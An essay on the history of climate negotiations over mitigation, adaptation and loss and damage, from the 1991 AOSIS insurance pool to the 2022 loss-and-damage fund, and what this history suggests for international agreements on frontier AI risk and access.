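# Climate Fights over Mitigation, Adaptation and Loss and Damage as a Precedent for AI Agreements

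## Mitigation, adaptation and loss and damage, and what they would mean for AI

International climate negotiations began in the early 1990s with the question of how to cut emissions. For three decades, developing states pressed for the talks to also cover money to prepare for a hotter climate and money for damage that was already happening. In 2022 they won a fund for the damage. Proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) often start from prevention too, in this case of disasters that the most powerful systems might cause. The climate dispute is a precedent for what may follow when states with other worries join the talks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, draws both warnings and models from climate diplomacy, but cautions that AI moves faster and involves a wider range of actors.

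The climate talks take place under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a 1992 treaty with 198 parties. The United States remains a party until its withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2026). The parties meet every year at the Conference of the Parties (COP). At COP27, in 2022, they agreed to create the loss-and-damage fund. At COP31, which closed in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, they failed to agree on a proposed "pact", according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

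The treaty groups countries using lists that still reflect their status in 1992, as the UNFCCC's *Parties & Observers* explains. Annex I contains the industrialised countries that were OECD members in 1992, plus Russia and other formerly communist economies. Those OECD members also make up Annex II and must help developing countries pay to cut emissions and adapt to climate change. All other countries in the treaty are "non-Annex I", a group of mostly developing countries that includes China.

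The lists apply the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. All states share a duty to act on climate change, but how much each must do depends on how much it contributed to the problem and what it can afford.

### Three responses to one flood

In late August 2026, floods along the Bhote Koshi, a river that crosses from China into Nepal, struck both countries. *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (Hong, 2026), written for the advocacy organisation Third World Network, described the floods as the backdrop to that year's climate talks. The ways to deal with such a flood in Nepal fall under three headings: mitigation, adaptation, and loss and damage.

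Mitigation, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, defines it, is anything people do to emit less greenhouse gas or to take more of it out of the air. The definition is in the IPCC's *Annex I*, a glossary unrelated to the treaty list of the same name. Nepal can do very little to protect itself through mitigation, because nearly all the gas comes from other countries.

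Adaptation is what Nepal does in its own valleys, such as installing warning sirens upstream, building higher bridges and banning construction next to the river. The IPCC distinguishes between soft and hard limits to adaptation. At a soft limit, a measure exists but the people who need it cannot get it, as when a village would move to higher ground but lacks the money. At a hard limit, no measure would keep the risk tolerable.

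Loss and damage is the harm that mitigation and adaptation do not prevent, such as deaths, destroyed roads and fields buried under gravel. In *FRLD Responds to Nepal Floods* (2026), Fill The Fund, a group that campaigns for larger payments into the loss-and-damage fund, put Nepal's recovery needs at $4.71 billion. Some losses have no price. *An interdisciplinary approach to the Loss and Damage fund* (Yaguma, Chin-Yee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of melting glaciers in East Africa and the Andes that nearby communities regard as deities.

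Neither the UNFCCC nor the Paris Agreement of 2015 formally defines loss and damage, as the think tank C2ES points out in *Understanding Financing for Loss & Damage Under the UNFCCC*. A 2012 literature review for the UNFCCC took the term to cover actual and potential climate impacts that harm people or nature in developing countries, which includes harm that a good sea wall would still prevent. Negotiators from vulnerable countries mostly mean harm beyond the limits of adaptation, according to the Loss and Damage Collaboration's *An Introduction to Loss and Damage*. The IPCC writes "Loss and Damage" for the political debate and "losses and damages" for the harm itself. Climate Foresight's *Loss and Damage* traces the lack of a definition to political controversies that go back to requests by the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), a negotiating bloc, in the early 1990s.

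A lot of money can depend on how a loss is classified. Yaguma and colleagues borrow a distinction between losses that countries avoid, losses they could have avoided but did not, and losses that no available measure would have stopped. Suppose a bridge in Nepal collapses because the government could not afford to build it two metres higher. A donor can call that a failure of adaptation, to be covered by existing adaptation budgets, while Nepal can call it loss and damage and ask for new funding. The UNFCCC's description of Annex II countries' duties covers help with emission cuts and adaptation but does not mention harm already done.

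### From emissions to AI capabilities

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier catastrophe is mass harm from such models. The usual examples are a biological or chemical weapon built with a model's help and a loss of human control over AI systems.

The idea of sorting responses to these dangers as climate policy does comes from *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses "capability-modifying interventions" for anything that changes which AI capabilities developers build or who can get hold of them. Adaptation takes both as fixed and reduces the harm that follows. A footnote explains that capability modification, like climate mitigation, tackles a risk at its source, while adaptation adjusts society to the risk that remains. It also cites an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation.

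Their case for adaptation rests largely on the falling cost of AI. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2020, needed at least $4.6 million of computing. Two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024 some 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A rule that applies above a fixed level of capability would therefore cover smaller and smaller developers, and perhaps one day private individuals. Safeguards inside the models do not solve this problem, because some developers leave them out, users with access to a model's internals can remove them cheaply, and thieves can take the model.

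If this is right, the parallel with mitigation is looser than the footnote suggests. A tonne of carbon dioxide that nobody emits causes no warming, but a dangerous capability that the leading firms withhold may appear a few years later in a much cheaper model. Capability modification will therefore often delay the hazard without removing it. Bernardi and colleagues do not conclude that it is pointless, and they say their main worry about their paper is that people will read it as a call for less capability modification.

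The framework is a causal chain with five steps. Someone develops a capability, and it then diffuses, or becomes available to users. Someone uses it in a way that could cause harm. An initial harm follows and leads to a wider impact, which might be measured in lives or money. Capability modification acts before the first two steps, and a different kind of adaptation acts before each later step. Avoidance makes the harmful use less likely, defence stops the use from succeeding, and remedy keeps the initial harm from growing.

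### An attack on a payment system

One of the paper's examples is a terrorist attack on critical infrastructure, which includes payment systems. In a hypothetical small island state, a single computer system at the central bank clears every card payment and bank transfer.

A company on another continent trains a model that is very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. It could have left that ability out, or trained the model to refuse requests to use it. If the company releases the model only through its own servers, it can watch for suspicious requests, cut people off, and let users in gradually. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can run a copy with the safeguards removed.

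If a criminal group gets the model and tries to use it against the central bank, avoidance means making the attack harder or riskier. Bernardi and colleagues suggest better detection of intruders and international agreements that help police track and prosecute attackers.

If the group attacks anyway, the system may still stay up if software engineers have already used AI to find and repair its weaknesses. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists this measure under "societal readiness". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, mentions older methods, including logins that need more than a password and networks divided into sections so that an intruder in one cannot reach the others.

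If all that fails and the system goes down, shops cannot take cards, wages do not arrive, and importers cannot pay for fuel or medicine. How bad it gets depends on remedy. If the bank has kept offline copies of its data, it can rebuild without paying a ransom, and staff who have practised a restart will be quicker at it. A compensation scheme can spread the losses so that they do not all fall on the shopkeepers who were hit.

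| Step | What acts before it | Nearest climate category | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Capability modification | Mitigation | The developer and its home government |
| Diffusion | Capability modification | Mitigation | The developer and its home government |
| Use | Avoidance | Adaptation, loosely | Police and courts, many of them abroad |
| Initial harm | Defence | Adaptation | The island state, if it has money and staff |
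| Impact | Remedy by backups and drills | Adaptation | The island state |
| Impact | Remedy by compensation | Loss and damage | Open |

The island plays no part in the first two rows. Like Nepal with emissions, it faces a hazard created by decisions made abroad, and the measures it can take itself come late in the chain and cost money. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) reports the objection that talk of "resilience" treats the technology as inevitable and passes responsibility to the people downstream, who then have to adjust. The paper responds by assessing what companies that deploy AI agents add to or take from a society's ability to cope, and tries this out on Microsoft's public documents.

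Avoidance fits the climate scheme badly, which is why the table says "loosely". Governments cannot prevent floods by threatening prosecution, but in the AI case a person usually stands between the product and the harm, and governments can deter or arrest that person. The developer can also blame that person for the harm.

The framework and the climate talks differ most in the last two rows. Bernardi and colleagues group backups and compensation as remedy, which they count as adaptation. This is reasonable for their purpose, since they sort measures by where they interrupt the chain, and both of these come after the initial harm. The grouping also fits a view of compensation as a way to improve the net outcome, in which it hardly matters who pays. They remark that people who lose their jobs to AI might receive more than they used to earn, leaving them financially better off.

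Developing states fought for years to have loss and damage treated separately from adaptation, and many of those who argued for it cared most about who pays. Money for backups helps a country prepare, but in their view whoever causes a loss owes the money for it. So anyone who carries the AI framework into a negotiation between states will probably have to split remedy into preparations and payment for harm. A compensation scheme in which the island's own banks pool their losses would meet the 2024 paper's definition, but it would not satisfy an island government that wanted the foreign developer to pay.

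Judging whether a loss got past adaptation also requires some idea of how much adaptation to expect. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) built on the 2024 paper by looking for ways to measure a country's readiness. Their three groups of indicators cover the background conditions that leave a society exposed, its capacity to cope in the immediate aftermath, and its longer-term capacity to adapt. For cyberattacks, the indicators include dependence on digital services, how quickly people install security updates, and the number of users of the programming site GitHub, as a stand-in for the supply of security professionals. When they tried the method on Australia, they found gaps, including uneven security practice across government. They could not say whether Australia's readiness was adequate, because nobody has defined what would be adequate. A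 small state with fewer statistics would be even harder to judge.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little concrete evidence on how effective any adaptation measures are against AI risks. It groups them by function into resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting afterwards, which is a narrower use of "adapt" than in the 2024 paper. Public funding is small so far. The UK AI Security Institute's grants for protecting societal systems totalled at most £4 million. AI adaptation has barely started as a field, whereas climate adaptation is large and fairly well understood.

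### Two cases that do not fit

If AI caused human extinction, there would be no victims left to compensate and no court to order payment or treasury to make it, so the bottom of the table would be empty. The 2024 paper comes close to this problem in its example of losing control to AI decision-makers. Bernardi and colleagues accept that such a loss could be an existential catastrophe, and propose that government agencies remove harmful AI systems from their roles, much as competition authorities break up corporate abuses. This remedy works only while the agencies still have the power to use it, so it would not be available after a permanent loss of control, even if everyone were still alive.

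Climate policy has no real equivalent to human extinction caused by AI. The nearest is a hard limit to adaptation, such as an island disappearing under the sea. Nobody can make good that loss, but the island's people are still alive to receive money or a place to live. Any payment for extinction would have to come beforehand, as a charge for exposing others to the risk, so it would be more like an insurance premium than damages.

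Adaptation would be more useful than compensation in an AI catastrophe because avoidance and defence act before the harm, though it is harder to say how well they would work. Success in managing other technologies does little to settle that question. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which examines routes to extinction without predicting it, acknowledges that aviation, nuclear energy and medicine all developed standards and regulators, but concludes only that improvement is possible.

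Loss and damage would not apply to extinction, but it would apply to many lesser catastrophes caused by frontier AI. An engineered pandemic that killed millions would leave survivors, orphans and bankrupt health ministries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists stockpiles of vaccines, antibiotics and equipment as the recovery measures for a biological attack, and states that had none would have good reason to ask who would pay.

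Access to AI fails to fit for a different reason. Many people already have it. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) reports that 53% of the world's population has used generative AI tools. Developing states may instead lack the computing power, training and technology to build on AI and govern it themselves. Help with these is called capacity-building. The same index scores countries out of 100 on responsible AI, and developed economies average 55 while developing ones average 27.

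A rural clinic that never gets a diagnostic model is worse off than it could be, but no AI system has harmed it. There is no hazard to cut at the source and no damage to repair. One might try to file its claim under adaptation, because the IPCC's definition includes exploiting "beneficial opportunities", and Bernardi and colleagues say much the same in passing before they set benefits aside. I

n their framework, though, adaptation takes the spread of AI as given, and the clinic is asking for precisely that to change. A longer growing season reaches a farmer without anyone's permission; a model reaches the clinic only if somebody supplies it. Access is a matter of diffusion, the second step of the chain, and a demand for more of it pulls against the restrictions that capability modification would place there.

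Access and defence sometimes overlap. If the island state wants a model to repair its central bank's software, that is both a request for access and a defence measure. Most of what a health or education ministry would want from AI does not fall into both categories.

Technology transfer is the closest parallel in the climate regime. The UNFCCC requires Annex II countries to "take all practicable steps" to promote the transfer of environmentally friendly technology to developing countries. *The AI Risk Spectrum* credits similar provisions, together with financial help, with making the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer attractive to developing countries. Sending a solar panel to Nepal helps to lower emissions, so the transfer serves the climate treaty's main aim, but transferring AI can conflict with the main aim of an AI treaty. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a developer removing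 virology knowledge from a model, which may hinder a bioterrorist but will also hinder students and the scientists who fight disease.

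## How developing states won adaptation and loss and damage, 1991 to 2022

In December 1991, while governments were still drafting the UNFCCC, Vanuatu proposed an International Insurance Pool on behalf of AOSIS. Industrialised countries would pay into the pool, and small islands and low-lying coastal developing countries would claim from it for losses caused by sea level rise. Governments left the pool out of the treaty and did not agree to a fund for climate damage until 2022.

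### The insurance pool

Under AOSIS's *An Insurance mechanism for the consequences of sea level rise* (1991), payments would have been compulsory. Half of each industrialised country's share followed its gross national product (GNP) and half followed its carbon dioxide emissions, both measured in the year before payment:

Share of the bill = ½ × (country's GNP ÷ all contributors' GNP) + ½ × (country's CO₂ ÷ all contributors' CO₂)

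A country with 30% of the group's income and 40% of its emissions would therefore have paid 35% of the total. AOSIS took the formula from the 1963 Brussels Supplementary Convention, under which states share the cost of nuclear accidents too large for the plant's operator to cover. The convention also bases half of each country's share on national income, but it bases the other half on the thermal power of the country's reactors. In Müller and Bakhtaoui's *L&D Pilot Funding Arrangements* (2023), James Cameron, a lawyer who worked on the proposal, recalls payments based on emissions per head, but the 1991 text contains no such provision.

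The formula also ignores past emissions (Linnerooth-Bayer, Mace and Verheyen, 2003, *Insurance-Related Actions and Risk Assessment in the Context of the UNFCCC*). Britain had burned coal on a large scale since the eighteenth century, yet it would have paid no more than a newer industrial country with the same income and current emissions. Toussaint (2023), in *Loss and Damage, Climate Victims, and International Climate Law*, found no explanation for this in the documents of the time. He thinks AOSIS probably followed the model of an international fund for oil spills, which also billed its members on the previous year's figures.

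Nobody would have paid anything until at least ten years after the treaty took effect, and then only if the sea was rising at an agreed rate. The delay would have given scientists time to work out how much damage to expect. No claims could be made until further global and local thresholds were met, and AOSIS thought that might take several decades. Until then the money could earn interest. At a real rate of 5%, $1 billion becomes $4.3 billion in thirty years.

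The proposal already separated adaptation from loss. A second fund would pay for sea walls and other protection built in advance, while the pool would cover land that people had to abandon and much of the cost of living with floods, such as raising houses on stilts. An administrator would ask whether the country could reasonably have avoided the loss, and would have to consider whether it had the money to do so. The bridge that Nepal could not afford to raise would have had a good chance of qualifying under that rule.

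AOSIS borrowed from a nuclear liability treaty. Such treaties first make the operator pay, whether or not it was at fault, and then draw on money from states. AOSIS copied only the state funding, so its proposal did not ask anyone to accept liability, though it still used the word "compensate". Michael Wilford, the insurance lawyer usually credited with the drafting, thought the ordinary legal tests would fail because it was too hard to trace a particular loss to a particular emitter.

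Industrialised countries opposed it anyway. Toussaint, drawing on archives and interviews with participants, describes steady resistance to any language about responsibility, liability or compensation, most firmly from the United States. Wilford's own account, in the United Nations University's *The insurance scheme proposed by AOSIS*, is milder. Wilford writes that the pool stayed in the draft until the last session, in May 1992, when negotiators removed all the substantive annexes because they had too little time to settle the details before the Rio summit. Some countries also felt that a framework treaty should not contain such mechanisms. Both accounts may be right, since a shortage of time would have helped the countries that opposed the pool.

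Developing states also made concessions because they wanted the United States, then the largest emitter, to join the treaty. At a meeting in Kuala Lumpur in early 1992, the G77, the main negotiating bloc of developing states, agreed to soften its language on guilt and historical responsibility. India, China and Brazil led the change. The bloc dropped a paragraph containing the polluter-pays principle and an obligation for rich countries to provide compensation.

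The Convention that governments signed that June commits all parties to adaptation measures (Article 4.1) and obliges developed countries to help particularly vulnerable ones meet the costs of adapting (Article 4.4). Article 4.8 asks parties to give "full consideration" to what they should do about the harm from climate change, including through funding and insurance, and lists small islands first among countries with special needs. The article also covers harm from climate policies, and oil exporters later used this provision to claim for lost revenue. Several island states declared on signing that the treaty did not affect their rights under the international law on liability.

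### Adaptation gets a fund of its own

Article 4.4 promised help with adaptation, but for the first decade the talks were mostly about cutting emissions. *Coming full circle* (Roberts and Huq, 2015) gives several reasons. Many negotiators believed that cuts would be enough, and it was unclear what poorer countries would have to adapt to. Some people avoided discussing adaptation because they did not want to look as if they had given up on prevention.

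That belief weakened in March 2001, when it became clear that the United States would not ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement that set emission targets for industrialised countries. Developing states pressed harder for the needs of vulnerable countries, and at COP7 in Marrakesh later that year they won three funds that could pay for adaptation.

One of them, the Adaptation Fund, raised money in an unusual way, through a levy on carbon credits. Under Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism, projects that cut emissions in developing countries earned credits that industrialised countries could buy and count towards their own targets. The fund received 2% of the credits from most projects and sold them. This was in effect an international tax, which finance ministries almost everywhere reject on principle. Müller and Bakhtaoui explain that the negotiators in Kyoto got round this objection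 by calling the levy a "share of proceeds" and saying its main purpose was to cover the mechanism's administrative costs. Because the money never passed through a national treasury, no parliament had to vote for it each year. But the fund's income depended on the price of carbon credits, which later collapsed.

AOSIS had less success with insurance. The Kyoto Protocol required parties to consider establishing it, and at Marrakesh the islands asked again for an insurance mechanism but got only workshops. According to Linnerooth-Bayer and colleagues, the UNFCCC could not afford to hold two of the workshops before the next COP, and when it asked governments for their views, only one group's reply mentioned the insurance pool AOSIS had proposed in 1991.

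### From Bali to Warsaw

The words "loss and damage" first entered a UNFCCC decision at COP13 in Bali in 2007, in a passage on adaptation, next to disaster risk reduction. CSSN's *Loss and Damage Finance* (2022), a briefing by social scientists who study opposition to climate policy, says AOSIS had pushed for the words in the workshops. Roberts and Huq see a link with the IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report of the same year, which drew attention to thresholds beyond which some natural and human systems might be unable to adapt.

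In 2008 AOSIS made a new proposal with three parts: insurance against extreme weather, compensation for gradual harms such as sea-level rise, and help with managing risk. As in 1991, rich countries would pay according to their income and emissions, but AOSIS no longer called the contributions mandatory. It added damaged coral reefs, lost fisheries and salt in groundwater to the list of harms. It also wrote that support for the scheme was "appropriately viewed as adaptation assistance", a classification that developing states spent the next few years trying to undo.

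At COP16 in Cancún in 2010, governments agreed only to a work programme on loss and damage, meaning studies and expert meetings. CSSN, which wrote its briefing for campaigners and reads the whole history as obstruction, considers this a way to put off a decision. Roberts and Huq, however, think the expert meetings of 2012 made the next decision possible. The programme may well have both delayed the money and given developing states time to prepare.

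The island states widened their coalition before COP18 in Doha in 2012. The Least Developed Countries (LDCs), a group of the poorest states, had focused mainly on adaptation, but after a meeting in Bangladesh they joined the islands on loss and damage. This surprised the developed states at Doha, where AOSIS (2012) again asked for a mechanism with a compensation component. China, Bolivia and six other countries wanted a "solidarity fund" to compensate for unavoidable losses.

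Developed countries replied that a fund would hinder adaptation and put a monetary value on people's lives. The United States tried to delete the paragraph creating a mechanism. It also refused to treat money for loss and damage as additional to the $100 billion a year that rich countries had promised in 2009 for mitigation and adaptation. Developing states refused any outcome without a mechanism. After 36 hours of talks, governments agreed to set up "institutional arrangements" at the next COP, including an international mechanism. The United States accepted this on condition that loss and damage stayed under the Cancún Adaptation Framework.

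Before the 2013 Warsaw meeting, members of the G77 and outside experts wrote a draft together in Italy with a grant from the Rockefeller Foundation. At the talks, the LDCs and AOSIS won the full backing of the G77 and China, which observers quoted by Dialogue Earth considered an exceptional show of unity. Two people told CSSN that developed states had meanwhile begun looking into who funded the groups working on loss and damage. The British government withdrew its funding from one of these groups, the Climate and Development Knowledge Network.

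Just before the conference opened, Typhoon Haiyan killed more than 6,000 people in the Philippines. In the opening session, Yeb Saño, who led the Philippine delegation, announced a hunger strike. Later the G77 walked out of a negotiating meeting, angry above all with the Australian delegates, who had worn T-shirts and seemed not to take the talks seriously. Campaign groups walked out of the conference the next day.

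By then the main dispute was over where to put the new body. Developing states wanted it directly under the COP, separate from adaptation. According to a report on PreventionWeb, a UN website on disaster risk, rich countries feared that a separate pillar would eventually bring demands for compensation. The G77's negotiator, Juan Hoffmaister, denied this. Sönke Kreft of the campaign group Germanwatch thought putting the body directly under the COP would have given loss and damage more political weight.

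The developing states lost that argument, and negotiators set up the Warsaw International Mechanism for Loss and Damage under the Cancún Adaptation Framework, with a review due in 2016. In a huddle on the conference floor, however, they added a sentence acknowledging that loss and damage "in some cases involves more than" what adaptation can reduce. The mechanism was meant to improve knowledge, coordinate the organisations involved and enhance "action and support", including finance. It had no fund for that last task because developed states had removed the stronger language on money from the G77's draft.

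Vanhala and Hestbaek (2016), in *Framing Climate Change Loss and Damage in UNFCCC Negotiations*, argue that the United States accepted even this much because the term "loss and damage" was vague. Some parties had spoken of liability and compensation, others of risk and insurance, and over time the term came to cover both. An island minister could support the mechanism as a step towards compensation while an American official supported it as a forum on risk management. The explanation fits the Warsaw text well, since hardly anything in it rules out either view.

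### The Paris bargain

Governments found it harder to stay vague in 2015, when they were negotiating a new treaty. All 134 members of the G77 supported a separate article on loss and damage. They had already left out compensation and any mention of who was responsible, because they knew the United States opposed both. The United States and its allies offered an alternative draft that did not mention loss and damage.

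Shortly before the conference, US Secretary of State John Kerry said the United States was willing to include loss and damage in a form that did not create "a legal remedy". Congress would never accept one, he said, and insisting on it would "kill the deal". The small island states would not accept a treaty that left loss and damage out.

The leaders of Jamaica, Saint Lucia, Tuvalu and the United States settled the matter in a closed meeting. The other countries saw the result in the final hours and could only accept or reject it. In Article 8 of the Paris Agreement, the parties recognise the importance of "averting, minimizing and addressing" loss and damage. Paragraph 51 of the accompanying decision adds that Article 8 "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation".

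Developing states had reversed their defeat at Warsaw, because the Paris Agreement covered loss and damage in its own article, Article 8, separate from the one on adaptation. In exchange, they had agreed that Article 8 would not provide a basis for compensation. *Loss and Damage finance in the climate negotiations* (Åberg and Jeffs, 2022) reports a general understanding that communities can still seek compensation in national and international courts.

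Separating loss and damage from adaptation had a drawback that attracted less notice. Article 9 obliges developed countries to provide money for mitigation and adaptation, but does not mention loss and damage. As long as loss and damage counted as adaptation, a developing state could at least argue that adaptation money should cover it. After Paris it was a separate topic with no budget. The wording of Article 8, which refers to "averting, minimizing and addressing" loss and damage, also proved useful to donors. Negotiators generally take "averting" to mean mitigation and "minimizing" to mean adaptation, so only "addressing" covers harm that has already happened. In later meetings the rich countries were careful to use all three words, while the G77 kept returning to "addressing".

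For the next few years developed states mostly kept money off the agenda. The Warsaw mechanism's 2016 work plan had only a placeholder for finance. In 2017 the United States, with support from Australia, Canada and the EU, suggested deleting references to climate finance from a draft. They and Japan preferred insurance, but this time the vulnerable countries or their citizens would normally buy the policies. Avinash Persaud, a climate envoy for Barbados, called insurance "victim pays, just in instalments". Toussaint notes that after Hurricane Irma a regional scheme paid Antigua and Barbuda $6.79 million, about 3% of the recovery costs on Barbuda, and that Malawi received 2.2% of its estimated losses from an African scheme.

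At COP25 in Madrid in 2019, governments set up the Santiago Network to connect vulnerable countries with technical advice. Three years later it was still only a website. Governments also argued at length in Madrid about who should oversee the Warsaw mechanism. Developed states wanted to put it under the Paris Agreement's governing body, where paragraph 51 would apply. Developing states wanted to keep it under the COP, which supervises the older Convention. Vanuatu's representative said that the country was "not afraid of the word 'compensation'" and that the lack of progress was pushing it towards the courts.

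### A dialogue at Glasgow

In the second week of COP26 in Glasgow, in November 2021, the G77 and China asked for a "Glasgow Loss and Damage Facility", with the support of all 134 members. The United States, the EU and Australia refused. Their stated reason was that governments could not create a fund before they understood how it would deliver money in practice. Åberg and Jeffs found that some developed countries still feared becoming liable for vast sums, even though paragraph 51 was supposed to have settled the question of liability.

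The conference ran past its scheduled end, and the G77 got the Glasgow Dialogue, two years of discussions about "arrangements for the funding of activities". Some developing countries called it a delaying tactic and said they expected it to end with a facility. Outside the formal talks, Scotland pledged £2 million and the Belgian region of Wallonia €1 million specifically for loss and damage. The sums were tiny, but governments in rich countries had until then treated such payments as taboo.

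At the first session of the Dialogue, in June 2022, the United States argued that humanitarian aid and disaster programmes already addressed loss and damage and could be improved. The developing states concluded that they needed a formal item on the COP's agenda, which would let the parties negotiate and adopt a decision, because a dialogue can go on indefinitely without producing one. The G77 and China proposed the item that same month.

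### The fund at COP27

In the summer of 2022, floods in Pakistan killed more than 1,700 people. *Taking Responsibility* (Gallogly-Swan, Meadway and colleagues, 2023) uses the disaster as an example of how a middle-income country can lose $30 billion in a single event. Pakistan also chaired the G77 that year, so the country with the year's most visible climate losses spoke for the whole bloc when it asked for a loss and damage fund.

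Negotiators worked through several nights on the agenda item before COP27 opened in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, on 6 November, and the parties adopted it that day. Its title referred to "funding arrangements responding to loss and damage". The conference president, Sameh Shoukry, read out the conditions, including that the discussion would "not involve liability or compensation". Developing states accepted this condition, as they had in Paris, to get the subject on the agenda.

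Few people expected developing countries to leave the conference with a fund. After months of interviews with negotiators and other officials from 21 parties, Åberg and Jeffs concluded in a paper published just before the conference that reforming existing organisations was the most realistic course in the near term. They warned against underestimating how hard it would be to persuade developed countries to accept a standalone fund. Germany and other G7 countries were promoting the Global Shield, a largely insurance-based initiative outside the UNFCCC.

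The G77 and China kept demanding that the conference create a new fund and leave the details for later. Developed countries wanted more time to compare options. The breakthrough came late on Thursday 17 November, the day before the scheduled close, when Frans Timmermans, the EU's lead negotiator, said the EU would accept a fund on certain conditions. He explained that the fund had not been the EU's idea, but that the EU was agreeing because developing countries were so attached to it.

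The EU's first condition was that the money should go to the most vulnerable countries. The second was a broad base of donors, including large emitters such as China, which counts as a developing country under the 1992 lists. In return, the EU also wanted stronger commitments to cut emissions.

This offer could have split the G77. A small island state had good reason to accept a fund reserved for the most vulnerable, even if that excluded Pakistan or required China to pay. The bloc stayed together, and the final text gave each side part of what it wanted. The fund is for developing countries that are "particularly vulnerable", but the decision does not define the term. It calls for money from "a wide variety of sources" and does not name China or anyone else as a donor. The EU got little of what it had asked for on emissions.

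The United States held out longer than the EU and dropped its opposition on the Saturday. For years it had argued that a new fund was unnecessary and that anything that looked like an admission of responsibility could expose it to claims. The agreed text addressed only the concern about claims. Kerry, by then President Biden's climate envoy, later told Congress that the United States would not pay climate reparations.

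The parties adopted the decision early on Sunday 20 November. It creates "new funding arrangements" and, within them, a fund. Toussaint describes this clumsy wording as a compromise between countries that insisted on a fund and those that preferred other channels. Gallogly-Swan and colleagues explain that developing states succeeded in confining the decision to action during and after a harmful event, such as rehabilitation and reconstruction. This made it harder for donors to count a flood warning system as a contribution to loss and damage. A committee had a year to work out who would pay, who could apply and who would run the fund.

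### Which causes mattered

Scholars and participants variously attribute the victory to the developing states' unity, their decision to give up the compensation claim, better science, and disasters that nobody could ignore. Comparing the conferences helps separate the effects of these factors, but only roughly, because several things usually changed at once.

The developing states' unity was clearly important. In 1992 the larger ones were prepared to drop compensation to keep the United States in the treaty, and the islands could not get their pool without them. From 2013 the whole G77 supported action on loss and damage, and the developed states conceded something at each major conference. The bloc's unity made the demand impossible to ignore and stopped the EU from reaching a cheaper settlement with the islands alone. But it does not explain why the bloc got a dialogue at Glasgow in 2021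 and a fund a year later, since it was just as united both times.

The Pakistan floods are the obvious explanation for that change, and Typhoon Haiyan played a similar part at Warsaw. In both cases the country that was hit had a prominent voice in the talks. One of CSSN's sources called the Philippine hunger strike a "public-relations nightmare" for the rich states. But governments had already promised a mechanism at Doha, a year before Haiyan, and the typhoon did not persuade them to fund it. Disasters probably affected how embarrassing it was to refuse more than what developing states received. In 2022 the subject was also formally on the agenda for the first time, and the host was Egypt, a member of the G77, whereas Britain had hosted the year before.

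IPCC reports seem to have influenced the negotiations more than attribution science did. Roberts and Huq show that adaptation and then loss and damage rose up the agenda as successive IPCC reports became more alarming, and it is hard to imagine the later demands without those reports. Attribution science estimates how much climate change altered the likelihood or strength of a particular event. It has made links that AOSIS could only hope for in 1991, when it built a ten-year wait into its proposal. Yet Toussaint finds that UNFCCC policymakers have received it with mixed enthusiasm, and some researchers worry that donors will demand such evidence before they pay. The COP27 decision does not require it, and there is little sign that attribution science directly influenced the negotiations, though it may have strengthened the moral case.

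The evidence most directly supports the explanation that developing states won by giving up the compensation claim, because their opponents said in advance that they would refuse any deal that included compensation. Kerry's remarks before Paris, paragraph 51 and the conditions on the COP27 agenda all support this explanation. *The Politics of (and Behind) the UNFCCC's Loss and Damage Mechanism* (Calliari, Surminski and Mysiak, 2019), a chapter of *Loss and Damage from Climate Change*, argues that Warsaw and Paris showed the power of weak states to shape how others talk about a problem, although it accepts that material power still played a role. It recommends going further and presenting payments as a mutual benefit that would, for instance, protect supply chains and reduce forced migration.

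Giving up the claim was not enough by itself, since COP27 came seven years after Paris. Developing states also may not have had to give up as much as they did. The 1991 proposal already avoided legal liability, but industrialised countries still rejected it, which suggests that they objected to compulsory payments as well as to blame.

Toussaint thinks that because the concession left nobody responsible for the damage, contributions became acts of solidarity or goodwill, and a government that gives nothing has broken no promise. Lisa Vanhala, in an interview written up by Long-Callesen (2025), similarly describes the fund's language as deliberately ambiguous about responsibility. The pool that Vanuatu proposed in 1991 would have required every industrialised country to pay an amount based on its income and emissions, whereas the 2022 decision contained no formula and did not oblige any country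 to pay.

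## What the loss-and-damage fund has delivered since 2022

In October 2026 the Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage made its first decision to support a country, provisionally setting aside $21.6 million for Nepal. It had not yet paid out any money. At the end of November, *Climate Loss And Damage Fund Exists, But The Money Doesn't* (2026), from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reported that demand far exceeded funding and that disaster-hit countries were still waiting.

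### How the fund works

The committee that COP27 set up to design the fund had 24 members, 14 of them from developing countries. According to Climate Funds Update, which publishes briefings on climate finance, developed countries argued that aid agencies and development banks already did a lot, and wanted the fund to fill a few gaps, such as help for people forced to move, in a limited number of especially vulnerable countries. Developing countries wanted it to cover everything from relief in the weeks after a disaster to years of rebuilding, as well as damage from slow changes such as sea-level rise, in any developing country.

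Governments adopted the committee's text on the first day of COP28, in Dubai in 2023. Under the text, the fund may pay for emergencies, sea-level rise, displacement and reconstruction, among other things, but the text also refers to a focus on "priority gaps". UNFCCC's *Fund for responding to Loss and Damage* confirms that the fund keeps the COP27 limit to "particularly vulnerable" developing countries. Many countries think they qualify, and Geographical, a British magazine, reports that 119 have asked for money.

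A board of 26 runs the fund, with 14 members from developing countries and 12 from developed ones. Developing countries have more seats than they do in many financial institutions, but their majority gives them less power than it might seem, because the board can only distribute what contributors choose to give.

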